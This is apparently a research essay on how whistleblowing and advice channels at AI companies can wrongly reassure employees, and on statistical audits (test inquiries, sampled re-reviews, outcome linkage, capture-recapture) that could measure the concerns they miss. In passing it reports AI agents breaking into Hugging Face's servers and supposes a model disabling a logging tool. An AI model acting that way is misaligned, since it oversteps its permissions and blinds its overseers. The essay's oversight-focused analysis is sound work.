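Third Opinion protects advice well against pressure from the employer. The experts have no meaningful involvement with any organisation related to the employee's own, and the employee can refuse to send a question to any expert who won't give their name. Its one weakness is that AIWI may be unable to check whether an expert has ties to a particular company, because employees need to disclose only the type of organisation they work for. AIWI could rule out everyone with ties to any leading laboratory, but that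 would exclude some of the best-informed people.

Letting Tom suggest experts is useful because he may know who understands the subject best. But he may also suggest people whose views he already shares, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

Asking several experts can catch mistakes that one would make alone. If there is time and everyone agrees, the process can include a Delphi round, in which experts see one another's answers and revise their own. How much extra experts help depends on why they make mistakes. Suppose each expert misses 40% of valid concerns, and the employee acts if at least one of them gives a warning:

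| Experts | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if half of each expert's misses come from a fact left out of the question |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 25% |
| Three | 6% | 21% |

In the last column, 20% of valid concerns look harmless to every expert because the question leaves out a crucial fact. Adding experts can't bring the miss rate below 20%, but changing the question could. An extra half-hour on the first call may therefore help more than a third expert.

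A Delphi round could help if one expert spots a danger that the others overlooked, but it could also lead that expert to back down after seeing that the others disagree. Doctors who reread scans were much less likely to report a major disagreement when they could see the first report. AIWI could guard against this by showing the employee the original answers as well as the revised ones.

### What OpenAI's own channels decide

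An internal adviser can look up facts that Third Opinion's experts will never hear. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, staff can take any concern to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance exchange messages with employees who stay anonymous. The next step depends on whether OpenAI treats the matter as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

| | Third Opinion | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
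|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | Independent experts | Company investigators | Compliance and subject experts |
| **What they try to determine** | When would this be worrying? | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| **Timing** | Can take several weeks | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | No stated deadline |
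| **Follow-up** | Employee can ask more questions | Possible check 30–45 days after some cases close | Notice that the review has ended |

None of these routes is designed to tell an employee directly whether a particular AI system is dangerous. OpenAI's safety review may still be the best option for an engineer who worries that managers approved a release without knowing about a failed test, because Compliance can ask the managers. But if the managers knew about the failure and underestimated it, the engineer might wrongly take approval of the process to mean that the risk is low.

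OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". The policy advises that if it was, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. That is sensible, since no company could reopen every decision that someone disliked. The policy also tells staff to speak up if a decision raises safety concerns. But an employee could conclude from this test that a well-intentioned and much-debated decision is safe, even if everyone in the debate relied on the same faulty measurement.

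An engineer may report that a logging tool was switched off before anyone knows whether a colleague or the model did it. If a colleague did it deliberately, in breach of company policy, OpenAI would class that as misconduct and aim to send an update within 30 days. If the model did it, the report would be an AI safety concern, with no deadline for an update.

AIWI found that the revised policy at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations for the earlier version. It welcomed the new deadlines, though OpenAI promises them only for misconduct. It found no way for employees to appeal an outcome. An appeal would be particularly useful after a mistaken reassurance, if the employee still had doubts.

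The policy also gives Compliance a larger role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI considers the change an improvement, but says it is still unclear how independent Compliance is from lawyers, human resources and executives.

### What other companies publish

In November 2025 Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although the company described three internal channels for AI safety concerns. By January 2026 it had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Such a policy is less useful to an employee who thinks a rule is too weak than to one who suspects the company has broken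 it.

AIWI reports that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral have published nothing or only fragments of their policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees. The Chinese company Zhipu AI declined to answer. Staff can still use a private policy, but outsiders can't check whether it includes any sensible steps for advisers to take with an uncertain concern.

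No company or service that advises AI staff appears to publish accuracy data. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates the openness of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and finds that none of them publishes outcomes. Some companies in other industries do publish figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Such statistics could show how many concerns a company received and how they ended, but not the miss rate.

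AIWI's description of its own service, Third Opinion, also omits the number of questions handled, the share that ended in reassurance and any estimate of how often the experts were right. Some figures may be risky to publish while the numbers are small, because a company might guess who had asked. AIWI could still publish a total once it was large enough to protect everyone's identity.

### What the law requires

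According to AIWI, California's SB 53 requires companies to have an anonymous channel for reporting serious AI risks, and to provide monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice to employees about their rights. AIWI found that OpenAI had the basic structure in place but that its policy did not explicitly promise the updates, reports or notice. OpenAI may provide them anyway.

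Monthly updates would help an employee who is waiting for an answer, and quarterly reports might let a director notice that several people have raised the same problem. But none of the duties AIWI lists requires a company to check whether the concerns it dismissed were valid, so a company could meet every deadline and still give false reassurance each time.

European law gives more protection to people who are unsure. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, staff in the EU can report a possible breach of EU law in good faith even if it is unclear how the law applies. Elsewhere, OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. That probably covers most people with a question, but someone asking whether a concern deserves attention may not yet believe that it does.

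The appendix also explains that EU law may protect someone who goes public, for example if they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time. A prompt but mistaken reassurance could make that protection harder to claim, because the company would have answered and the employee would have to argue that doing nothing was not appropriate. Staff can still go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first.

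These protections cover reports to authorities, or in some cases to the public. The outside bodies OpenAI lists are regulators, law enforcement, legislatures and other government agencies. Independent researchers are not on the list, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An employee who wants expert advice without that risk has to keep the question vague.

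### What insiders know about their channels

Before launching Third Opinion, OAISIS spent about a year on research and spoke to more than 50 people in the field. It concluded that the lack of a neutral source of advice was a major obstacle to dealing with AI problems. This conclusion is plausible, but OAISIS was about to offer such a service, and the people willing to talk to it may have been unusually worried.

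AIWI later interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. In an anonymous survey, one insider wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. A former insider claimed that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size or percentages with these accounts, so they show what some insiders fear but not how common those fears are, or how many insiders doubt their own ability to judge a concern.

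A newer survey could be more informative. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers how people evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses controlled recruitment routes and questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

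Even a well-run survey will have trouble reaching the employees who matter most here, those who believed a false reassurance. They don't think they had a serious concern, so they may not bother to take part. Every question is optional, so AIWI may also be unable to compare companies if too few people name their employer.

AIWI's study of named insiders has the opposite bias. All six tried internal channels before going public, which suggests that people often get their first answer from inside the company. But AIWI chose people who eventually spoke out, so the study would exclude anyone whose company had talked them out of a valid concern.

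### The firings at OpenAI

Events in 2026 may have changed whom employees are willing to ask. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the dangers, according to Fortune (2026). The signatures show that many staff will put their names to a general worry, but reporting a particular incident is riskier because it may involve a colleague's work or confidential records.

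Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, though he wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

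According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was reading an executive's e-mail. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

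OpenAI rejects the three researchers' account. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An internal memo expressed agreement with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside safety organisations.

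OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding them, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Without the details, other employees can't learn from the case which kinds of outside contact to avoid, even if the three did break clear rules. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

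The researchers believe the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is probably true of some, but nobody has measured it. Some employees may turn from internal channels to anonymous outside advice. Others may decide any contact with outsiders is too dangerous, particularly if they believe an anonymous report, collected by AIWI, that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare leaked news with internal messages. These employees might keep quiet, or remove so much detail from a question that no expert could give a useful answer.

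When people are dismissed or resign, the remaining staff also lose colleagues they might have asked informally for advice. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. People like them know both the company's systems and the outside experts. They could still give advice after leaving, but their knowledge would gradually go out of date, and a public dispute with the company could make their neutrality harder to trust.

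Fear could do damage that a channel's miss rate would not reveal. In the example of 200 concerns, suppose fear keeps away 140 of the 200 people, including 4 of the 10 with valid concerns. An equally skilled adviser still misses 40% of the valid concerns that arrive, or about 2.4 of the remaining 6. As a result, 6.4 of the 10 people with valid concerns get no warning, up from 4. If fear also makes the questions vague enough to halve the adviser's ability to tell valid concerns from invalid ones, the figure rises to about 8.

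## How can a channel be checked for the concerns it missed?

A channel's own records rarely show its misses, because people investigate only the concerns that advisers escalate. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*. It arises when people who test negative are less likely to get the definitive check than people who test positive.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so there were probably about 50 cases in that group, not 5. The same adjustment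 gives about 67 cases among the patients with abnormal scans, so the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

If an advisory channel checks none of the people it reassures, its apparent miss rate is zero, however many valid concerns it dismissed. Researchers often make the same mistake, which is known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

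Satisfaction scores don't reveal missed concerns, because someone who has just heard that nothing is wrong may be very satisfied. In 2006 the White House defended the help line of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. It said that 84% to 85% of callers were satisfied and argued that this reflected the line's "high accuracy rate". But many callers probably couldn't tell whether an answer was right, since people who already knew it would have had little reason to ring. Substantiation rates don't reveal missed concerns either.

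### Sending test inquiries

A test inquiry is a scripted question from a researcher or auditor who knows what a good answer looks like. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used test inquiries to check the Medicare line in July 2004 for its report *Medicare* (2004). Auditors wrote 20 questions on common topics, listed the facts a correct answer had to include, and had the agency in charge confirm them. They picked six of the questions without telling the agency which, and invented family details to make them sound real. They asked each of the six 70 times, at random times that matched the line's usual traffic.

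Staff answered 61% of the 420 calls correctly and 29% wrongly. The other 10% produced no answer, often because staff had transferred the caller to a closed office. Accuracy varied widely between questions. When callers asked whether their mother could get a $600 credit towards medicines, 55 of 70 answers were wrong. Some of her income didn't count towards the limit, but staff looked only at the total. A caller who believed them would have had no reason to apply, much as a falsely reassured employee has no reason to report a concern.

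GAO also counted an answer as wrong if it avoided the question. In 20 calls about whether a husband should enrol in part of Medicare, staff said it was a personal decision. Similarly, an adviser who tells an engineer that reporting a concern is a personal choice has not said whether the concern is serious.

Routine monitoring made the line look much more accurate than test calls did. In April 2004, a contractor that listened to real calls rated about 94% of them accurate. That same month, consultants made 49 test calls about a new drug benefit and found that accuracy ranged from only 39% to 69%, depending on the question. The gap may partly reflect the consultants' choice of an unfamiliar subject, but incomplete answers could also pass the monitors' checklist.

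In 1988, GAO made 1,908 test calls to the US Internal Revenue Service's tax help lines and found that 36% of the answers were wrong. Staff had particular difficulty when they needed to ask the caller for more information. An AI adviser also needs to be able to ask for more information when a question is deliberately vague.

More recent tests have also found many errors. Inspectors from TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, made 91 unannounced visits to IRS offices in 2025 for *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026). They received full assistance on 61 visits and got a wrong answer on 28 of these (46%). Twenty of the errors were on one question, about recovering a share of a refund that had gone towards a spouse's debts. The inspectors chose offices convenient for their staff, so the 46% may not apply to other offices.

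An auditor could test an AI advisory channel with, for example, 30 valid concerns and 30 harmless ones. Experts would agree on the right answers in advance, and some concerns would leave out a crucial fact to see whether the adviser asked for it. Without the harmless concerns, an adviser that told everyone to act would get a perfect score. If the adviser missed 12 of the 30 valid concerns, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. Most other methods would need more cases to produce an estimate, because valid concerns are rare in a channel's ordinary work.

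The estimate would apply only to concerns like the invented ones, and advisers can object that the test was unrealistic. The White House (2006) complained that GAO's later test callers were not real Medicare members and so lacked the identification numbers that staff asked for. Test callers would face a similar obstacle if advisers check whether they work at an AI company. Test inquiries also take up experts' time, and an invented report to a company hotline could start a real investigation, so Soltes kept the scripted messages vague. A channel could reduce its experts' resentment by warning them that a few of next year's questions will be tests.

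Attaching large rewards to the results is risky. The American insurer UnitedHealth sued the agency that runs Medicare over a single test call from a French speaker, which the company said had never connected. It claimed that the resulting lower rating cost it $190 million in bonuses, according to Becker's *CMS ups UnitedHealth, Centene star ratings after court challenges*. A judge ordered the agency to recalculate the rating without the call, Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group’s Request for New ‘Star Rating’* reports.

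### Reviewing a random sample of reassurances

Auditors can look for missed concerns by having experts judge again a random sample of cases that ended in reassurance. The experts shouldn't see the original answer, and mixing in some cases that ended in a warning would stop them from guessing it.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* describes a scoring method that such a check could use. Two trained doctors separately read each hospital record and rated from 1 to 7 whether someone had missed a chance to make the diagnosis. A rating of 5 or more meant an error, and 3 or 4 meant the doctor was unsure. They resolved disagreements and unsure cases in meetings with senior doctors.

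Reviewers need to avoid judging an adviser by facts that only emerged later. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, counted an error only if there was evidence that someone could have acted differently. That is a fair way to judge a doctor, but it would leave false reassurances that the adviser could not have avoided out of a channel's miss rate. Reviewers could instead record separately whether the concern was valid and whether a competent adviser could have known that it was.

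A large precedent comes from England and Wales, where police sometimes cancel a recorded crime after deciding that no crime took place. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* describes a 2014 inspection in which the police inspectorate reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found one in five wrong, including more than 200 decisions to cancel a recorded rape. In over 800 cases, there was no record that anyone had told the victim about the decision.

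The FBI did a similar review in 2017 of terrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016. It found that 6% needed more investigation, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists* (2020). A sloppy assessment may still reach the right conclusion, so this doesn't mean that 6% of the people were dangerous. But some of the cases led to new investigations.

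The FBI's lawyers also warned that running new database checks on everyone in the closed cases could infringe their civil liberties. A re-review at an AI company could likewise renew suspicion of a colleague whom an adviser had cleared. Reviewers could limit this harm by first checking whether the original facts justified the reassurance, and seeking new information only if they did not.

Re-review works best when the reviewers can look beyond the adviser's notes. A company's auditors might be able to search its test logs for a fact that the adviser never asked about. Reviewers at an outside service would usually see only the question the adviser saw, so they would catch errors of judgement but not errors caused by missing facts.

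### How many reassurances to review

Suppose a channel handles 1,000 concerns, of which 50 are valid, and reassures 900 people. Reviewers check 100 of those 900 cases at random and find that the channel hasn't missed any valid concerns. At 95% confidence, it could still have missed as many as 25 across all 900 cases, or half of all the valid concerns. If it had missed 25, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

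The calculation is simple. Each miss has an 8 in 9 chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all *K* misses do so is roughly (8/9)^*K*. This falls to about 5% when *K* is 25. Larger samples give a tighter limit:

| Reassurances reviewed, with no misses found | Misses that could remain, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 of 900 | 25 |
| About 350 of 900 | 5 |
| About 400 of 900 | Just under 5 |

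The result is weaker if reviewers can overlook valid concerns. If they recognise only 80% of the missed concerns they read, the limit after 100 clean reviews rises from 25 to just over 30.

A single miss changes the estimate considerably. If the 100 reviews turn up one miss, the best estimate is 9 misses among the 900, and the upper limit rises to 40. Cronin and Vickers warn about the same instability. In their scan example, the scan's estimated sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if disease is found in one rather than two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans.

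Small channels can't avoid the problem by reviewing the same fraction of their cases. If a service reassures 40 people and reviewers find no misses in 20 of those cases, there could still be 4 misses among the other 20. A service of that size should probably have someone review every reassurance.

A larger channel can save work by concentrating on the gravest concerns. Suppose 100 of the 900 reassured cases involved something like stolen model weights or falsified safety results. If reviewers check 39 of these at random and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the channel missed at most 5 of the 100. A simple random sample of all 900 would need about 350 cases to include that many grave ones.

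The reviewers could then check 61 of the 800 ordinary cases, for a total of 100 reviews. If they found no misses there either, as many as 36 could still remain among the ordinary cases, so the reviewers would know more about grave concerns but less about the rest.

When auditors sample grave cases at a higher rate than ordinary ones, they must reweight the sample before estimating the total number of misses. Suppose they review 39 of 100 grave cases and find 3 misses, and review 61 of 800 ordinary cases and find 1. Each grave case reviewed represents 100/39, or about 2.6 cases, and each ordinary one represents 800/61, or about 13. The estimate is therefore 3 × 2.6 + 1 × 13, or about 21 misses. Without reweighting, 4 misses in 100 reviews would give an estimate of 36 among all 900 cases.

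After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the FBI began giving extra scrutiny to tips that mention threats to life, with help from software that turns speech into text, according to WGCU News (2018). Hospitals use computer searches to find suspicious cases, such as unexpected return visits, as *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes. But *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* reports that AI screening tools also flag many records with nothing wrong in them. A channel that uses such a tool should still check a sample of the cases the tool doesn't flag, because reviewing only flagged cases won't reveal what the tool missed.

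### Tracing incidents back to earlier questions

When something goes wrong, a channel can search its records to see whether anyone asked about it beforehand. After the Parkland shooting, the FBI found two earlier tips, as its deputy director told the Senate in the *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018). One, from September 2017, reported an online comment about becoming "a professional school shooter", posted under the gunman's name. The FBI closed the case because it believed it could not identify who posted the comment.

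In January 2018, a friend of the gunman's family phoned the FBI to say that the gunman had bought weapons and might attack a school. The operator found the earlier tip, consulted a supervisor and closed the matter. The records later helped the FBI understand its mistake, but having both tips together did not prevent it.

A famous failure also shows little about how often a channel makes mistakes. The FBI received about 1.5 million calls and online tips in the year before the shooting, and nine out of ten produced no lead, according to The Gazette. Investigators need to trace many incidents back to the channel to estimate its error rate.

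Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, looked for earlier emergency visits before 187,188 hospital admissions for stroke in nine American states. In 12.7% of admissions, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. Some of those visits were coincidences. In 1.2% of all admissions, the earlier diagnosis was headache or dizziness, which doctors are known to confuse with stroke.

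The timing of the visits helped separate misses from coincidences. Visits for headache and dizziness were concentrated in the last few days before the stroke, whereas visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the 30 days. An AI channel could look for a similar pattern. If questions about monitoring became more common just before a monitoring failure, but questions about unrelated subjects did not, some of the people asking about monitoring had probably noticed the problem.

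OpenAI could search its internal channels for questions that preceded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. But one company has too few serious incidents for reliable statistics, so the search would be better if it included minor ones, such as a failed test that nobody noticed until after a release. Even then, it would miss valid concerns that never led to a known problem. Investigators who know what happened may also read too much into a vague question, so they should mix in questions from before uneventful periods and judge them all without knowing which is which.

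### Linking answers to what happened next

Researchers can also follow everyone who received advice, including those who were reassured. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire and the surrounding area. They counted a call as a miss if the adviser recommended self-care or non-urgent assessment and the caller died or needed organ support within 30 days. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance response* used the same outcomes to check decisions about whether to send an ambulance.

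| | NHS 111 | Ambulance line |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 40,261 | 12,653 |
| Callers who died or needed organ support | 3% | 11% |
| Miss rate | 26% | 5% |
| Serious outcomes among callers judged less urgent | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The ambulance line missed a much smaller share of serious cases than NHS 111 did, partly because it sent an ambulance to 84% of callers. But callers who did not get an ambulance were more likely to become seriously ill than those NHS 111 had judged non-urgent, because a larger share of the ambulance line's callers were seriously ill to begin with. A channel that published only one of these two rates could therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is.

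The 26% also overstates outright false reassurance. Of the 310 people NHS 111 missed, it told only about 85 (7% of all the serious cases) to look after themselves and referred the rest for a non-urgent assessment.

Repeat calls were an important warning sign. Among people who became seriously ill, those who called the line at least three times had about four times the odds of a non-urgent rating on their first call, compared with those who called once. An AI channel could automatically assign a case to a new reviewer when the asker returns still worried.

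The linkage didn't require researchers to know who the callers were. The ambulance service sent the callers' details to a national data body, which matched them with hospital and death records. The researchers received data with codes in place of identifying details. Both organisations removed the records of anyone who had opted out of such research.

A trusted third party could do the same with a company's advice records and its incident reports. Matching incidents to concerns would be harder, because an engineer's question has no equivalent of a patient number. A warning that prevents an incident will also look like a false alarm.

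### Estimating the total from two channels

If two channels serve the same employees, the overlap in the valid concerns they identify can suggest how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a company's internal line identifies 30 valid problems in a year, an outside service identifies 20, and 12 are on both lists. The internal line caught 12 of the outside service's 20, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all valid problems, its 30 represent a total of 50:

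total = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50.

The two channels found 38 different problems between them, so about 12 were missed by both. Because these numbers are small, the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to 70.

The estimate assumes that every problem is equally likely to reach a given channel and be recognised by it, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. It also assumes that the set of problems stays the same over the period, and that someone can tell when two reports concern the same problem.

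AI channels would probably break the second assumption. Both channels catch obvious problems more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. But if employees turn to the outside service mainly after the internal line dismisses their concerns, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 100. The two errors may not cancel out.

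The total also includes problems that nobody raised with either channel, so it doesn't measure false reassurance alone. A company could still use it to judge whether it has probably found most of its problems or only a few. Matching the lists may expose the people who asked for advice, particularly if the outside service has promised not to learn where they work.

### Checking a channel that deletes its records

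Most of these methods need records, which anonymous channels such as Third Opinion delete. Such a channel can still check some of its answers.

The simplest option is to review conversations before they are deleted. The IRS keeps recordings of its calls for only 60 days, but its quality staff draw a random sample in that time. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings and found inaccurate information in 14 of them. An AI channel could have a second expert check a sample of answers while the asker can still log in, so that any mistakes can be corrected. One more person would then read the question and may recognise where it came from, so the reviewer should use the channel's own secure system and take no copies.

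A channel could also delete the text and keep only the general subject, the severity, whether the answer was reassuring and whether the reviewer agreed, though nobody could then check whether the reviewer was right. The remaining details could still identify someone if only one person had asked about stolen model weights that month. Marincowitz and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by rounding their totals to the nearest five and hiding small numbers. An AI channel could do the same, and record the year instead of the date.

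A channel could trace incidents without keeping the questions by offering askers a receipt, a digitally signed copy of the question and answer. The asker could present it if the problem later came to light, and the signature would prove it was genuine even after the channel had deleted its own copy. But an employer that found the receipt on the asker's computer would have strong evidence of outside contact, so askers should be able to refuse receipts and should keep any they accept off work devices. Receipts also can't provide a miss rate, because people whose concerns proved serious have more reason to come forward than people whose concerns did not.

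The fourth option is to ask the person's permission to follow up. A channel might invite people to log in after three months and say whether anything has changed. Longer contact gives an employer more chances to detect it, and the channel has to keep the login code active for longer. AIWI's system can't send reminders, so people who believed a false reassurance might be the least likely to return.

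Low response rates can make the results very uncertain. Suppose 300 of 900 reassured people reply, and 6 of them report that their concern proved valid. If the other 600 had valid concerns at the same rate, the channel missed 18 in total. If none of the 600 had a valid concern, it missed 6, and if they had them at twice the rate, it missed 30.

For a small anonymous service, review before deletion seems the best place to start. It doesn't depend on the asker's memory or willingness to return, and it lets the service correct a mistaken answer before anyone acts on it. Keeping rounded verdicts for a year or more would let the service collect a sample large enough to publish.

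### What to publish, and who should do the checking

A channel could publish a short set of figures once a year. For the channel with 1,000 concerns, they might look like this, if 25 of its 100 warnings proved correct:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| People reassured, warned and left without an answer | 900, 100 and 0 |
| Reassurances reviewed, and how the channel chose them | 100, at random |
| Misses found | 0 |
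| False omission rate, at 95% confidence | At most 2.8% |
| Miss rate, at 95% confidence | At most 50% |
| Valid test inquiries missed | 12 of 30 |

Publishing both limits would prevent the channel from advertising the 2.8% alone. The channel should also state how often its reviewers disagreed and how it counted answers such as "probably fine, but keep watching", because scoring rules can greatly change the results. For example, when GAO made 300 test calls to Medicare call centres for doctors, it rated only 4% of the answers both correct and complete.

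When the IRS tested its own help line in 1989, its testers were, if anything, slightly stricter than GAO's auditors, although people who run a channel may be tempted to relax the scoring rules. The IRS and GAO first agreed on 62 test questions and what counted as a correct answer. IRS staff then made 14,876 anonymous calls, and 62.8% of the answers were correct, according to GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990). GAO listened to 577 of the calls and scored 391 answers as correct, compared with 377 by the IRS.

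About two weeks into the test, IRS officials created a category for answers that fell short of the agreed standard but that they considered "not wrong", and used it to report a higher accuracy rate. They also based an early figure on only 29 of the 62 questions, according to GAO (1989). GAO objected that many of the "not wrong" answers were incomplete and could mislead taxpayers. The IRS promised that the following year it would report only results based on jointly agreed criteria.

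A similar division of work could suit AI companies. Someone inside the company can review its internal records more easily than an outsider. But an independent auditor should approve the scoring rules beforehand, rescore a random sample and publish the results. The auditor should not depend on the company for future work. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution audits, could both help.

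An outside service such as Third Opinion would need a different auditor, ideally someone with technical expertise who has no role in choosing the service's experts. The auditor would see only anonymised questions, so the service wouldn't have to reveal anything new about the people who asked them.

The auditor also needs the power to find out what happened to the concerns the channel missed. After the FBI identified its inadequate terrorism assessments, it took no adequate action on nearly 40% of them for 18 months, and re-examined them only when the Inspector General asked why. A channel that finds it gave false reassurance should correct it at once if it can still reach the person who asked.
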